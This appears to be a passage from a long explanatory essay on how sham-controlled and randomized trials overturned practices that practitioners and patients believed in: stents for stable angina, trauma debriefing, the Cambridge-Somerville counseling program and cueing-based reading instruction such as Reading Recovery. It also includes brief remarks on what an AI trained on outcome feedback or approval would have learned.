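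Critics objected that few patients outside a trial take three angina drugs, as *Long-acting nitrate use before and after revascularization to evaluate angina* recounts, and that the drugs might have left PCI little to improve. The same research group responded with ORBITA-2, reported in *A Placebo-controlled Trial of Percutaneous Coronary Intervention for Stable Angina* (Rajkumar, Foley and colleagues, 2023). Patients at 14 British hospitals stopped their angina drugs and recorded their pain every day on a phone app. After two weeks the researchers excluded anyone who had reported no angina or whose arteries did not restrict blood flow, which left 301 people.

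Each patient wore headphones that played music in the procedure room. Doctors sedated the patients until they no longer responded to voice or touch, and a computer then assigned them to PCI or the sham. Patients in the sham group stayed sedated for at least another 15 minutes. The staff who later cared for the patients did not know who had received a stent, and both groups went home with the same paperwork and anti-clotting drugs. When the researchers asked patients before discharge which procedure they had had, their answers were no better than guesses.

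This time PCI clearly helped. After 12 weeks the PCI group had 0.3 episodes of angina a day and the sham group 0.7. On a questionnaire, 40% of PCI patients were free of angina, compared with 15% after the sham, though most still had symptoms with a stent in place. PCI patients could also exercise for about 60 seconds longer, but a single drug at full dose adds 48 to 55 seconds. Rajkumar and colleagues also cite an unblinded trial from three decades earlier, in which balloons without stents appeared to add 96 seconds. The patients were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that expectation accounted for part of the older figure.

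The two sham trials together suggest that PCI relieves pain best in patients who take little medication for it. Guidelines reserve PCI for patients whom drugs have failed to help, and Rajkumar and colleagues suspect that this selects those who benefit least.

A trial in March 2026 extended the finding to completely blocked arteries. *Randomized, Placebo-Controlled Trial of Chronic Total Occlusion Percutaneous Coronary Intervention* (2026) calls it the first placebo-controlled test of PCI for this condition. Fifty patients stopped their angina drugs but could restart them if needed, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ORBITA-CTO* (2026). MIMS's *PCI eases angina symptoms in symptomatic single-vessel CTO* gives an odds ratio of 4.38 for a better symptom score, with an interval from 1.57 to 12.69. The benefit is probably real, but with 25 patients in each group its size is very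 uncertain. When the results came out, North American guidelines gave PCI for these arteries one of their weaker recommendations and European guidelines gave it a slightly stronger one, according to Mahadevan (2026), in *A randomized, placebo-controlled trial of chronic total occlusion PCI in stable angina*.

### Why patients improve after a procedure that does nothing

Angina changes over time, and some patients would have improved anyway. In COURAGE, the share of patients free of angina rose in the first year by 54 percentage points among those who had PCI and by 45 points among those who started on drugs alone. A cardiologist who followed only the PCI patients could easily have credited the stent with all of their improvement. Boden and colleagues could not say how much of the improvement in the drug group came from the angina drugs and how much from other treatment such as statins, and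 some of it may have been the natural course of the disease.

Expectation adds to the improvement, as the sham trials show. Regression to the mean is a third cause, and it would operate even if the disease never changed in the long run and nobody expected improvement. Symptoms vary from week to week, and people see a doctor when theirs are unusually bad, so the next measurement will tend to be closer to average.

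Suppose a clinic scores the severity of angina from 0 to 100. Let μ be the average score, and ρ the correlation between a patient's scores at two visits. If the average and spread of scores stay the same from one visit to the next and the relation between visits is a straight line, then a patient who scores *x* at the first visit has an expected score at the second of

E[X₂ | X₁ = x] = μ + ρ · (x − μ)

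With an average of 50 and a correlation of 0.5, a patient who scores 70 should score 50 + 0.5 × 20 = 60 next time with no treatment at all. If the doctor performs a procedure between the visits, she sees this improvement whether or not the procedure did anything:

| True effect of the procedure | Expected score at the next visit | Improvement the doctor sees |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers severity by 5 points | 55 | 15 points |
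| None | 60 | 10 points |
| Raises severity by 5 points | 65 | 5 points |

Even the harmful procedure looks helpful. Measuring patients several times before treatment reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If a patient averages 70 over four visits, and the correlation between any two visits is 0.5, the expected score at the fifth visit is 66.

People don't make this correction naturally. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe a university student who could read fluently at four. Most people who are asked to guess her grades pick a figure as impressive as her early reading, although the two are not highly correlated. A doctor who assumes that a patient at 70 would have stayed at 70 makes the same mistake.

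Heart attacks and deaths are not subject to this kind of regression, but without a comparison group they can still make a treatment look more successful than it is. In COURAGE, about 81% of the PCI patients were alive and had not had a heart attack after 4.6 years, compared with 81.5% of the patients treated with drugs alone.

### When experience teaches

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment, while Gary Klein, also a psychologist, had studied experts such as fire commanders who make good decisions in seconds. They agreed that experience produces real skill under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that the available signs predict what will happen or which action will work. People must also be able to learn those signs through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Nurses in intensive care can learn to recognize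 an infection in a newborn before the blood test confirms it, because the signs are real and the test result comes soon. Forecasters of distant political events get no better with experience, because the events are too unpredictable.

An interventional cardiologist meets both conditions when learning to open an artery. The X-ray shows the result immediately, and the operators in COURAGE succeeded with 93% of the narrowings they tried to open. Deciding whether the patient should have the procedure is a different skill. For pain, the feedback comes quickly but is ambiguous, because patients tend to improve either way. For heart attacks, it comes years later, if at all, and the doctor never learns what would have happened to the same patient on drugs alone. Kahneman and Klein call this unevenness "fractionated expertise", and warn that professionals find it hard to tell where their own skill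 ends. Their confidence doesn't help them tell, since people can feel just as sure of a wrong intuition as of a right one.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth used the term "wicked" for environments in which feedback teaches the wrong lesson. His example is a doctor in the early twentieth century who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked by feeling each patient's tongue and didn't wash his hands in between, so he infected his patients and his predictions kept coming true. Stents are a milder case because the cardiologist doesn't cause the disease. But the feedback still seems to confirm the decision to operate nearly every time, and thirty years of practice would only have made the cardiologist more convinced.

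### The outcome feedback an AI would need

An AI that learned only from what happened to patients after PCI would have made the same mistake. If its developers had rewarded it for each point that a patient's severity fell, then in the example above it would have received an average of ten points per patient treated at 70, even if the procedure did nothing, and it would have learned to recommend PCI. Kahneman and Klein report that statistical algorithms often predict better than clinicians when the available signs are weak, because the algorithms use those signs consistently. Such an algorithm might predict very accurately which patients will be free of pain a year after receiving a stent, but its predictions would not show whether those patients needed one.

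The AI would at least need results for similar patients who had no procedure. Records can supply a comparison group, but the study of 10,627 patients had one and still made early procedures look better for survival than ISCHEMIA later found. Older studies of this kind remain in the literature that a model might search. Random assignment avoids such misleading comparisons and also deals with the disease's natural course and regression to the mean, since both affect the two groups equally. It is enough for comparing deaths, because believing in a stent hardly changes whether a person dies.

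Randomizing recommendations is not enough to measure how well PCI relieves pain. If an AI had recommended PCI to a random half of its patients, it would have seen roughly the same result as COURAGE, in which 66% of the PCI group and 58% of the other group were free of angina after a year. It could not have told how much of the difference came from expectation. An AI that talks to patients can't easily remove this effect by itself, because they know what it advised and what treatment they had. It would also have to track their other treatment, since PCI did little measurable good in people on three angina drugs but clearly helped people on few or none.

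Feedback of this quality takes years to collect. ORBITA-2 took more than four years to recruit and follow 301 patients, and the trial of blocked arteries took four years to enroll 50.

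## Trauma debriefing and the counselling of boys, two practices their recipients praised

Therapists and mentors can judge their work by little except how their clients seem and what those clients tell them, whereas a cardiologist can see on an X-ray that an artery has opened. Recipients praised two of their practices that did badly in randomized trials. One is debriefing, a single session in which people talk through a trauma soon after it happens. The other is a 1940s program that gave boys years of friendly counseling to keep them out of trouble. The evidence that either did lasting harm is weaker than commonly believed, but the trials did not find the benefits that recipients reported.

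### How debriefing became standard practice

People with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) keep reliving a terrifying event, avoid anything that reminds them of it, and stay on edge. In 1983 Jeffrey Mitchell, a psychologist and former firefighter, published a method for preventing such problems in emergency crews. *Revisiting the debriefing debate* (Stileman and Jones, 2023) describes its usual form. One to three days after a bad incident, the crew meets for one to three hours with a mental health professional and a specially trained colleague. The crew members go over what happened and what they thought and felt. The leaders then explain that such reactions are normal, suggest ways of coping, and look out for anyone who needs more help.

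Counselors soon began using similar sessions with people very different from fire crews. Rose, Bisson and colleagues (2002), in *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, found accounts of debriefing for train drivers who had seen people jump in front of their trains, jurors from disturbing murder trials, and patients who had recovered from testicular cancer. Most people could refuse, but some British police forces and banks in Britain and Australia made the session compulsory. Employers hoped debriefing would prevent PTSD and any resulting lawsuits.

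*Single session debriefing after psychological trauma* (2002) calls debriefing standard practice. According to *Prevention of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder After Trauma*, counselors considered exposure to a traumatic event reason enough to offer a session, so they did not first check who was at risk. A model trained to imitate trauma counselors of the 1990s would therefore have offered a session to nearly everyone exposed to such an event.

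The theory behind debriefing was that early treatment prevents later illness and that people heal by expressing what they feel. As with stents, experience seemed to confirm the theory, because most people recover from a trauma anyway. Rose and colleagues cite a study of road accident victims in which only 11% had PTSD a year later.

### Trials of the single session

In *Randomised controlled trial of psychological debriefing for victims of acute burn trauma*, Bisson, Jenkins and colleagues (1997) randomly assigned 133 adults with burns to individual or couple debriefing or to no debriefing. Interviewers who did not know which patients had been debriefed followed up 110 of them. After 13 months, 16 of the debriefed patients (26%) had PTSD, compared with four of the others (9%). But the debriefed group had started with worse burns and more distress, both of which predicted a poor outcome. Stileman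 and Jones report that the difference disappeared after adjustment for injury severity.

A trial at an Oxford hospital had the same weakness. Researchers assigned 106 people who had been in road accidents to an hour's debriefing, usually held within two days, or to none. A research worker went through the accident in detail with each debriefed patient, encouraged them to express their feelings, and told them that talking was better than suppressing their thoughts. Four months later, the debriefing had brought no benefit.

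*Psychological Debriefing for Road Traffic Accident Victims* (Mayou, Ehlers and Hobbs, 2000) reports a three-year follow-up of 61 of the patients. Those who had been debriefed reported more psychiatric symptoms, pain and money problems than those who had not. The two groups did not differ significantly in their overall scores for trauma symptoms. But among patients who had been very distressed at the start, the debriefed ones were still ill and the others had recovered. That comparison is alarming, but it rests on only 17 people.

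The debriefed patients also had more serious injuries to their arms and legs. Most of the differences remained after adjusting for this, though several became only marginally significant. The difference in pain was still the clearest, which is odd. Distress can make pain worse, but a bad leg injury is a more obvious cause of pain three years later than an hour of conversation, so the groups may have differed in ways that the injury scores did not capture.

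A larger trial in Amsterdam tested which part of a debriefing mattered. Sijbrandij, Olff and colleagues (2006), in *Emotional or educational debriefing after psychological trauma*, assigned 236 survivors of assaults and accidents to one of three groups. The first had a session reliving the event and their emotions in detail, the second had a session on stress symptoms and how to cope, and the third had no session. Psychologists then scored everyone's PTSD symptoms on a scale from 0 to 68.

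| Average PTSD score | Emotional session | Educational session | No session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the session | 19.9 | 19.9 | 17.7 |
| 2 weeks after | 18.1 | 16.2 | 15.9 |
| 6 weeks after | 14.4 | 11.9 | 10.5 |
| 6 months after | 10.2 | 9.3 | 9.6 |

Scores fell by roughly half in every group, with no significant difference between groups after adjustment for starting scores. A quarter of the participants began with at least two symptoms of hyperarousal, such as being constantly on guard or sleeping badly. Among them, the emotional session led to worse symptoms at six weeks, but the difference had gone by six months. Sijbrandij and colleagues suggest that reliving the event may keep an agitated person agitated. They also point out that only about 5% of participants developed PTSD, so the trial could have missed small effects. The session was also later than usual because of an ethical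 requirement to wait two weeks.

Rose and colleagues reviewed 15 trials, most of them of poor quality, and could combine the results of nine. People who were debriefed had more severe symptoms than people who had no session, by 0.11 standard deviations after one to four months, 0.26 after six to 13 months and 0.17 after three years. The 95% confidence interval barely excludes zero at six to 13 months (0.01 to 0.50) and runs from −0.34 to 0.67 at three years. These results make a useful preventive effect unlikely but leave open whether debriefing does harm. Rose and colleagues concluded that compulsory debriefing should stop, and this doesn't require proof of harm, because nobody should have to attend a session that doesn't work.

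The trials do not show a consistent delay before harm from debriefing appears. *Leveraging the Single-Session Intervention approach to address psychological distress* notes that the trials with the longest follow-up were more likely to show harm, which could mean that the damage takes time to appear. But in the two long trials that reported harm, on burns and road accidents, the debriefed patients had the worse injuries. In the road accident trial, the most distressed patients were already doing worse at four months. In Amsterdam, the harm came early and then faded.

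Better reasoning could have raised doubts before any of these trials. If only about one accident victim in nine will have PTSD after a year, giving everyone a session can prevent the disorder in only a few people and takes up everyone else's time. But reasoning could hardly have settled whether recounting the event does harm. *Treatment of posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* suggests that recounting it may interrupt natural recovery. Yet several sessions of cognitive-behavioral therapy appear to help people who already have marked symptoms, and treatments for traumatic stress generally also involve confronting the painful memory.

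### The defense of the group method

Supporters of debriefing reply that these trials did not test Mitchell's method, an argument Stileman and Jones set out. Mitchell designed a long group session for colleagues used to emergencies. The burn and road accident trials gave short sessions to injured members of the public. The session leaders often had little training and made patients describe the event in detail instead of giving a brief overview. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises against debriefing, conceded that no trial of the original group method had met its standards.

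The objection is fair, but it only shows that the group method lacked evidence. Stileman and Jones analyzed studies of debriefing after traumas at work, accepting even those without random assignment or a comparison group, and still found no consistent sign that it prevented or reduced PTSD symptoms. However, *Social Support Interventions and Post-Trauma Psychopathology in High-Risk Professionals* describes two randomized trials in which debriefing had small benefits for soldiers under heavy stress. The group method may help some teams a little, but a model that imitates today's guidelines would probably not offer it to them.

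Recipients' opinions did not distinguish useful sessions from useless ones. Supporters had cited debriefing's popularity as evidence that it met a need. Stileman and Jones describe a review by England's public health agency of early support for people in dangerous jobs, most of it based on debriefing. Symptoms did not change in 12 of the studies, but participants in six of those still rated the support as helpful. They may have been right in a sense, because people can value company and attention after a terrible day whether or not it affects their later symptoms, but employers were paying to prevent those symptoms.

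### Five years of counseling, by coin toss

In 1930, Richard Clarke Cabot, a professor of medicine and social ethics at Harvard, was appalled to read that 80% of the men in a study of one Massachusetts reformatory had gone back to crime. He wanted to reach boys before their first arrest, so he founded the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study in two cities next to Boston. It was the first randomized trial in criminology.

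Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2022) describe the study's design in *Cohort Profile*. Schools, churches, welfare agencies and the police suggested boys aged 5 to 13 from poor neighborhoods. They included both "difficult" and "average" boys so that taking part would not mark a boy as a delinquent. Psychologists rated the boys on 142 characteristics, such as health, aggressiveness and home life, and matched 650 of them into 325 similar pairs. A coin toss then decided which boy in each pair would have a counselor.

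The counselors visited about twice a month for an average of five and a half years. They took the boys on trips, tutored them in reading and arithmetic, and advised their families. McCord (1981) records in *Consideration of Some Effects of a Counseling Program* that over 100 boys received medical or psychiatric care and almost half went to summer camp. The other boy in each pair got no special help. Cabot died a few weeks before the program began in June 1939. Wartime shortages cut the program to 253 pairs in 1942, and it ended in 1945.

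The program was unusually generous, but its methods were conventional. McCord and McCord (1959), in *A Follow-up Report on the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study*, say the program used many practices then common in welfare work, including family guidance and help with schoolwork. A model that imitated good social workers of the period would have recommended much the same.

### Results that changed with the date

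Researchers have followed these boys for more than 70 years.

| Follow-up | Measure | Counseled | Not counseled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | Had appeared in court | 30% | 28% |
| 1956 | Had a conviction for a serious crime | 42% | 38% |
| 1975–1979 | Had an "undesirable outcome" | 42% | 32% |
| 2016–2018 | Had died | 94% | 89% |

The first two follow-ups found no significant effect on crime. Joan McCord, a criminologist who ran the second with her husband William, expected a longer follow-up to reveal benefits. By 1979 she and her assistants had located 98% of the men, who were then about 47. In Freakonomics Radio's *When Helping Hurts*, her son and a former assistant recall the interviews. The men who had been in the program remembered their counselors very warmly, and some said unprompted that they would have ended up in prison without their counselors' help.

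The records did not support this. McCord defined an undesirable outcome as a conviction for a serious crime, death before the age of 35, or a diagnosis of alcoholism, schizophrenia or manic depression. Of the counseled men, 42% had at least one of these, compared with 32% of the others. The counseled men were also more likely to have stress-related illnesses such as high blood pressure, and to find their work unsatisfying. Among the men who had broken the law, the counseled men were more likely to have done so repeatedly. McCord was so surprised that she redid the analysis from the beginning.

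If one ignores the pairing, the 95% confidence interval for that ten-point difference runs from about two points to 18. The same calculation for the 1956 figures gives a range from four points fewer convicted men in the counseled group to 13 points more. The 1956 finding of "no effect" was therefore compatible with harm as large as McCord later found. Some of the apparent change may also have come from measuring more outcomes. The 1948 follow-up examined only crime, the 1956 one added alcoholism, and the third added health, work and death.

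*Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019) traced deaths up to 72 years after the program. In the 235 pairs where both men could be accounted for, 220 counseled men and 210 uncounseled men had died, a relative risk of 1.05 (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.11). Welsh, Zane and colleagues conclude that the earlier harm to survival had not persisted.

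That conclusion may be too reassuring, because the surviving men were between 84 and 92. As a group dies out, the relative risk of having died approaches 1, even if one half of the group died much younger than the other. The death rate is more informative because it takes into account when the men died. It was 1.18 times as high among the counseled men as among the others, with an interval from 0.98 to 1.41, which is consistent with anything from no harm to substantial harm. Early deaths were too rare to settle the question, since only 18 counseled men and 14 others died before age 40.

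### Was the counseling to blame?

McCord first suggested that the counselors had raised the boys' expectations of life without giving them the means to fulfill them, and that the boys became disillusioned when the help ended. She later favored the explanation that the summer camps had contributed to the harm, because boys inclined to get into trouble spent weeks there together with little supervision and could win each other's admiration by misbehaving. Much of the harm appeared among boys who had gone to camp, and those who had gone more than once did worst.

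The camp explanation fits what criminologists know about the influence of friends, but the coin toss does not support it, because counselors chose which boys to send and may have picked those already in the most trouble at home. McCord and her co-authors acknowledged this. The same problem affects another finding her son mentions, that longer counseling went with worse results, since counselors might well have stayed longest with the boys who worried them most.

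There is also some doubt that the program did harm at all. Welsh and colleagues' profile of the study collects several criticisms. McCord's first report on the 30-year results, in 1978, didn't compare the men pair by pair, though her 1981 analysis did. Eight boys joined the program without a coin toss, and 40 were brothers whom the organizers kept together. The two groups looked alike at the start, but the small differences favored the boys without counselors on 19 of 20 characteristics. For example, 38% of the counseled boys had no father at home, compared with 32% of the others. Such characteristics tend to occur together, so bad luck in the assignment could have put the counseled boys at a slight disadvantage on most of them at once.

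When the organizers cut the study to 253 pairs, they dropped each counseled boy together with his partner, which kept the groups equal in size. But they chose which pairs to drop partly by how well the counseled boy had cooperated and how much effort his counselor had already spent. His partner had no counselor, so nobody could judge him in the same way. This may have made the remaining groups less alike, though it is hard to say in which direction.

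The results give moderate evidence that the program harmed some of the boys and much stronger evidence that it didn't achieve its purpose. Northeastern University, whose researchers now run the study, says the counseled men had done no better on any outcome after 30 years. The researchers have begun to trace the men's crimes into old age, which may show whether the difference in repeat offending lasted.

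### What approval would have taught an adviser

A man who says his counselor kept him out of prison is comparing his life with one he did not live. He may be right, since a program can help some boys and hurt others, but he cannot check. The best evidence of how he would have fared without a counselor comes from the boys whom the coin toss left without one. By 1956, 95 of them had a serious conviction, compared with 107 of the boys with counselors. An AI rewarded according to the counseled men's answers would have learned to offer more of the same program, probably including the camps.

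Training an AI on practitioners' approval would also have taught it to continue these practices. Trauma counselors believed in debriefing, and the social workers who visited the boys were doing what their profession considered good work. Even McCord, who knew the records better than anyone and already had two disappointing results, expected to find a benefit. An overseer who scored each action by how promising it seemed would have approved every debriefing session. User ratings of chatbots have the same limitation, because a user knows only the conversation that took place.

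Rewarding an AI for improvement in symptom scores instead of recipients' approval would not have been enough. In the Amsterdam trial, scores fell over six months by 9.7 points after the emotional session, 10.6 after the educational one and 8.1 with no session. The AI would therefore have ranked doing nothing last, although the trial found no benefit from either session. The people without a session had started about two points lower, so they had less room to improve. Even with a comparison group, developers would have needed to adjust for starting scores.

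They would also have had to decide when to measure. A questionnaire at the end of a debriefing would mostly have recorded gratitude. In Amsterdam, a check at six weeks would have revealed some harm to the most agitated people, but a check at six months would have missed it. In the Cambridge-Somerville study, the signs of harm became clear only after 30 years, which is too long to wait before correcting an adviser. But the 1948 result showed no measurable reduction in crime after years of expensive work, and that would have been enough reason for a city to stop paying for the program, even without knowing whether it was useless or harmful.

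### Do therapists get better with experience?

If therapists learned from their results, their patients should do better as the years pass. Goldberg and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Do Psychotherapists Improve with Time and Experience?*, using the records of 170 therapists and 6,591 of their patients. The records covered nearly five years of work for the average therapist and almost 18 for the longest-serving. Patients had filled in a questionnaire about their symptoms and daily functioning, so the researchers could measure how much each one improved during treatment.

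The therapists were competent, and their patients improved about as much as patients in clinical trials do. On average, patients improved very slightly less as their therapists gained experience, whether the researchers measured experience in years or in patients seen, though some therapists' results improved. The overall decline was too small to matter to a patient. It remained after adjustment for several differences between patients, but because nobody assigned the patients at random, the more experienced therapists may still have received harder cases. The study is better evidence that ordinary practice brings little improvement than that it makes therapists worse.

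As the therapists gained experience, fewer of their patients quit early. This fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions for learning from practice, since a therapist finds out within a week or two whether a patient returns, but seldom learns how the patient is doing a year later. Staying in treatment may be good for patients, but it is also a form of approval, and the therapists got more of it while their patients' symptoms improved no more than before. On this evidence, a model trained only on the most experienced therapists would lose fewer patients than one trained on beginners, but the patients who stayed would probably recover no better.

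## Teaching children to guess words from context, against evidence from outside the profession

For decades, many American teachers told beginners to guess an unfamiliar word from its context. Psychologists who studied reading gave the opposite advice and had evidence that guessing is what poor readers do. A developer who wanted an AI tutor to imitate experts would have had to choose between the two groups. Most of the earlier cases offered no such choice, because practitioners shared an error and no rival group of experts had a well-tested alternative.

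### Three clues to an unknown word

Phonics teaches children how letters represent sounds, so that they can work out an unfamiliar word by sounding out its letters and blending the sounds. Three-cueing instead teaches them to use the meaning of the story, the structure of the sentence, and the letters, often only the first one. The teacher asks which word would make sense, sound right and look right. In *At a Loss for Words*, the journalist Emily Hanford describes a kindergarten lesson in which the teacher covers the last word of a sentence with a sticky note. The picture shows a butterfly, so the teacher guesses "butterfly", uncovers the word, and points out that it starts with a *b*.

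The theory came from Ken Goodman, an education professor. Goodman (1988) recalls in *Reading Miscues* that in 1962 he began analyzing the mistakes people make when they read unfamiliar texts aloud. In a 1967 paper he called reading a "psycholinguistic guessing game" and argued that readers need fewer of the letters as they improve. Marie Clay, a developmental psychologist in New Zealand, separately reached similar conclusions by the same method. If a child read "horse" where the book had "house", she would infer that the child was relying too much on the letters and should think harder about what made sense.

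Listening to children's reading errors can show what they do when they don't recognize a word, but not how good readers recognize words or whether children who guess become good readers.

Goodman's theory became the basis of "whole language" teaching, which had spread across the United States by the late 1980s. Clay built hers into Reading Recovery, a tutoring program for struggling first graders. Irene Fountas and Gay Su Pinnell, two American teachers who learned the method from her, later wrote best-selling guides and a widely used reading assessment. Lucy Calkins put cueing into another popular curriculum, Units of Study. Teachers also learned cueing from each other. Education Week (2019) reported that they often pick up methods from trusted colleagues and mentors. It also reported that nearly six in ten professors who train teachers favored "balanced literacy", which usually combines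 some phonics with cueing.

Books for beginners made the method look successful. In many of them, every sentence is the same except for the last word, which children can guess from the picture. Hanford describes a first grader in Oakland whose book had the sentence "My little dog likes to eat with me" beside a picture of a dog licking a bone. Without hesitating, he read that his dog liked to lick his bone. A teacher who wasn't following the text would have thought he was reading fluently.

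### What skilled readers do

In 1975 Keith Stanovich, then a graduate student in psychology, set out with a colleague to test Goodman's idea. They gave word-reading tasks to people of various ages and abilities, expecting skilled readers to rely more on context. Instead, poorer readers relied on it more, and skilled readers recognized words instantly without it. Other researchers have confirmed this many times, according to Hanford. They also found that skilled readers take in the whole sequence of letters, which is how they tell "house" from "horse", and that even skilled readers can guess only a fraction of words from context alone. Context still matters for understanding a passage once the reader has identified the words.

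These experiments refute Goodman's account of skilled reading, but they don't prove that cueing is bad teaching. Poor readers may guess because they can't sound words out, in which case discouraging guessing might achieve little. Concluding that guessing causes poor reading would be like cardiologists' assumption that extra heartbeats caused the deaths that followed them. Experiments on teaching are needed to find out whether cueing is bad teaching. Hanford quotes a research synthesis on one group of such studies, in which more children developed reading disabilities when teachers taught them to identify words by context and prediction than when teachers relied mainly on letters and sounds.

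The best-known summary of the teaching experiments is the National Reading Panel's 2000 report to the US government. The panel pooled 38 experiments, with 66 comparisons between systematic phonics and other kinds of teaching. Phonics raised reading scores by an average of 0.41 standard deviations, enough to move a typical pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 66th. The effect was about 0.55 when phonics began by first grade and 0.27 when it began later.

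Critics thought the panel had overstated its case. In 2003 Gregory Camilli, Sadako Vargas and Michele Yurecko reanalyzed its studies, taking more account of how the programs differed, and estimated the advantage of systematic over less systematic phonics at only 0.24. They also calculated that adding language activities and individual tutoring might triple the effect. Others objected that the comparison classes had received very different kinds of teaching, so a school that already taught some phonics couldn't predict its gain from the average. The panel's estimate and the reanalysis both favor systematic phonics, but neither isolates the effect of cueing, since a teacher can give good phonics lessons and still encourage guessing.

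### Reading Recovery after five months

Reading Recovery gives the weakest readers in first grade a daily half-hour lesson, one-on-one with a specially trained teacher, for 12 to 20 weeks. The child rereads familiar books, works on words and letters, writes a little and tries a new book, while the teacher records errors and their likely causes. At least 2.4 million American children had been through the program or its Spanish version by 2022.

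May, Sirinides and colleagues (2016), in *Reading Recovery*, report one of the largest randomized trials ever conducted in elementary schools, with 6,888 pupils in more than 1,200 schools. Within each school, the researchers paired pupils with similar test scores and randomly assigned one of each pair to the tutoring program. The other had ordinary lessons and whatever extra help the school normally gave. After 12 to 20 weeks, the tutored children scored 0.30 to 0.42 standard deviations higher on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills. Their reading had grown at 131% of the national average rate for first graders over about five months.

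That is strong evidence that the lessons helped in the short term, but the benefit may not have come from cueing. The lessons also included letter-sound practice, and daily individual attention from a trained teacher might help a child whatever the method.

The trial couldn't measure lasting effects, because the comparison children received the same tutoring in the second half of the year. To measure those, the researchers used a regression discontinuity design in a separate sample of schools. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Efficacy Follow-Up Study of the Long-Term Effects of Reading Recovery* explains that teachers ranked their pupils by score on the Observation Survey, an early reading assessment that Clay had devised, and assigned the lowest scorers to Reading Recovery until the places ran out. Children just below and just above the cutoff were nearly alike, but only those below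 it got a tutor.

If X is the first-grade score, c the cutoff and Y the score some years later, the effect of the program is

effect = (E[Y] as X approaches c from below) − (E[Y] as X approaches c from above)

The researchers estimate the two terms by fitting a line or curve to the pupils' scores on each side of the cutoff and comparing their heights at the cutoff. If the line through the tutored children's third-grade scores reaches 195 there and the line through the other children's scores reaches 200, the estimate is that the program lowered the scores of children at the cutoff by five points. This estimate is sound if nothing else that affects later reading changes abruptly at the cutoff.

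The researchers could check the method against the trial's short-term results. *Replication of Large Scale RCT Results with Regression Discontinuity* (May, Jones Sarfo and Englert, 2018) estimates the immediate effect at 0.65 to 0.78 standard deviations in schools on the same federal grant as the trial, and at 0.81 to 0.84 in other schools. The trial's own figure was 0.88 to 0.90. All of these figures come from Clay's survey and are much higher than the gains on the Iowa test, probably because the survey is closer to what the tutors teach.

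### Reading Recovery after three years

May, Blakeney and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Impacts of Reading Recovery through 3rd and 4th Grade*, linked the first-grade records to state reading tests for 9,879 pupils in third grade and 6,345 in fourth. The tutored pupils scored about half a grade level to a full grade level lower than similar pupils who had not been in the program.

| When | Test | Effect at the cutoff, in standard deviations |
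|---|---|---|
| Right after the lessons | Observation Survey | +0.68 |
| End of first grade, about five months later | Observation Survey | +0.30 |
| Third and fourth grade | State reading tests | −0.19 to −0.43 |

The first two figures come from pupils who started in 2011, and the last from pupils who started in several different years. The advantage had already more than halved by the end of first grade, which was a reason to expect it to fade but hardly a reason to expect it to reverse. In 2016 the researchers had too few third-grade scores to reach a conclusion.

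Sparks (2022), in *Concerns Raised Over Reading Recovery's Long-Term Effects*, reports that the team could trace fewer than a quarter of the pupils into third grade and only 15% into fourth. These losses would distort the comparison if different kinds of children went missing on the two sides of the cutoff, but the researchers found no such difference. The traced pupils could still be unrepresentative. If the program lowered scores by 0.3 among the quarter who were traced, an average gain of 0.1 among the rest would bring the overall effect to zero.

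The Reading Recovery Council of North America defends the program in *Revisiting the Recently Reported Longitudinal Study of Reading Recovery*. Its first objection is to the missing pupils. Its second is that the groups weren't equivalent, because the comparison children were better readers from the start. The second objection is weak because the study's design allows for that difference and compares the groups only at the cutoff, where the difference disappears. The study is still limited, because its result applies to children near the cutoff, who were the strongest readers in the program. It provides little evidence about the very weakest, who may have gained more.

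The Council also cites a British study that found benefits at age 16. In UniServices' *Beyond simplistic debates*, McNaughton, a New Zealand researcher, mentions a paper from that country's government that found small positive effects on schools three to ten years later. The government paper is weaker evidence than a comparison at a cutoff, because schools can differ in many ways besides their use of Reading Recovery.

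The program's main reply is that its job ends in first grade and that good classroom teaching has to follow. Henry May, who led both American studies, thought this plausible because about 40% of the tutored children got no further help after first grade. But Hanford and Peak (2022), in *New research shows controversial Reading Recovery program eventually had a negative impact*, point out that the tutored children were more likely than the comparison group to get extra help later. A lack of later help therefore doesn't easily explain why they ended up behind. The reply also fits badly with advocates' earlier promise, reported by Shanahan in *How Can Effective Teaching Do Harm?*, that children would leave the program able to keep improving by themselves, with no need for remedial teaching.

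Critics of cueing had a different explanation. Long before the follow-up, they had argued that guessing works in first-grade books but fails as texts get harder and the pictures disappear, so children who never learned to sound words out will seem to have caught up and then fall behind. May said this could be what happened. He would not call the program harmful, and still considered it perhaps the most effective way to produce gains in first grade. The follow-up is good evidence that the gains did not last for children near the cutoff and moderate evidence that these children ended up worse off, but it can't show that cueing was the cause.

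An AI tutor rewarded for reading gains after five months would have learned to teach like a Reading Recovery teacher, and its developers could have defended this with an excellent randomized trial. But the first-grade score was a surrogate outcome for reading well later, and a larger trial of the same length would not have shown how well the children went on to read. Tests that states were already giving measured this two or three years afterward.

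### What teachers do now

American practice has moved a long way toward phonics. *More States Are Taking Aim at a Controversial Early Reading Method* (Schwartz, 2025) reports that three-quarters of teachers in kindergarten to second grade said in 2019 that they used cueing. By 2022 the figure was 61% in a similar survey that included preschool. In a fall 2025 survey of more than 1,200 teachers by the Fordham Institute and RAND, 68% favored phonics, 2% favored cueing and 30% favored both equally, according to *How the Science of Reading Is Reshaping Teaching* (Schwartz, 2026). Favoring a method is not the same as using it, so the 2025 figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. About four in five teachers in the 2025 survey said they would first help a pupil who is stuck on a word to break it into parts.

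The change is uneven. *Nearly One-Third of Teachers Still Use 'Discredited' Reading Methods* (Harkay, 2026) reports that support for the newer approach was 9 to 15 percentage points lower in poor schools than in better-off ones. An AI that imitated local teachers would have given its worst advice in poor schools, where bad teaching does pupils the most harm. Teacher training is changing too. *Many Teacher Training Programs Fail to Align with 'Science of Reading' Theories* (Meltzer, 2026) describes a June 2026 review in which slightly more than half of training programs taught scientifically grounded methods, up from a quarter three years before. About one in five got an F, and hundreds declined to take part.

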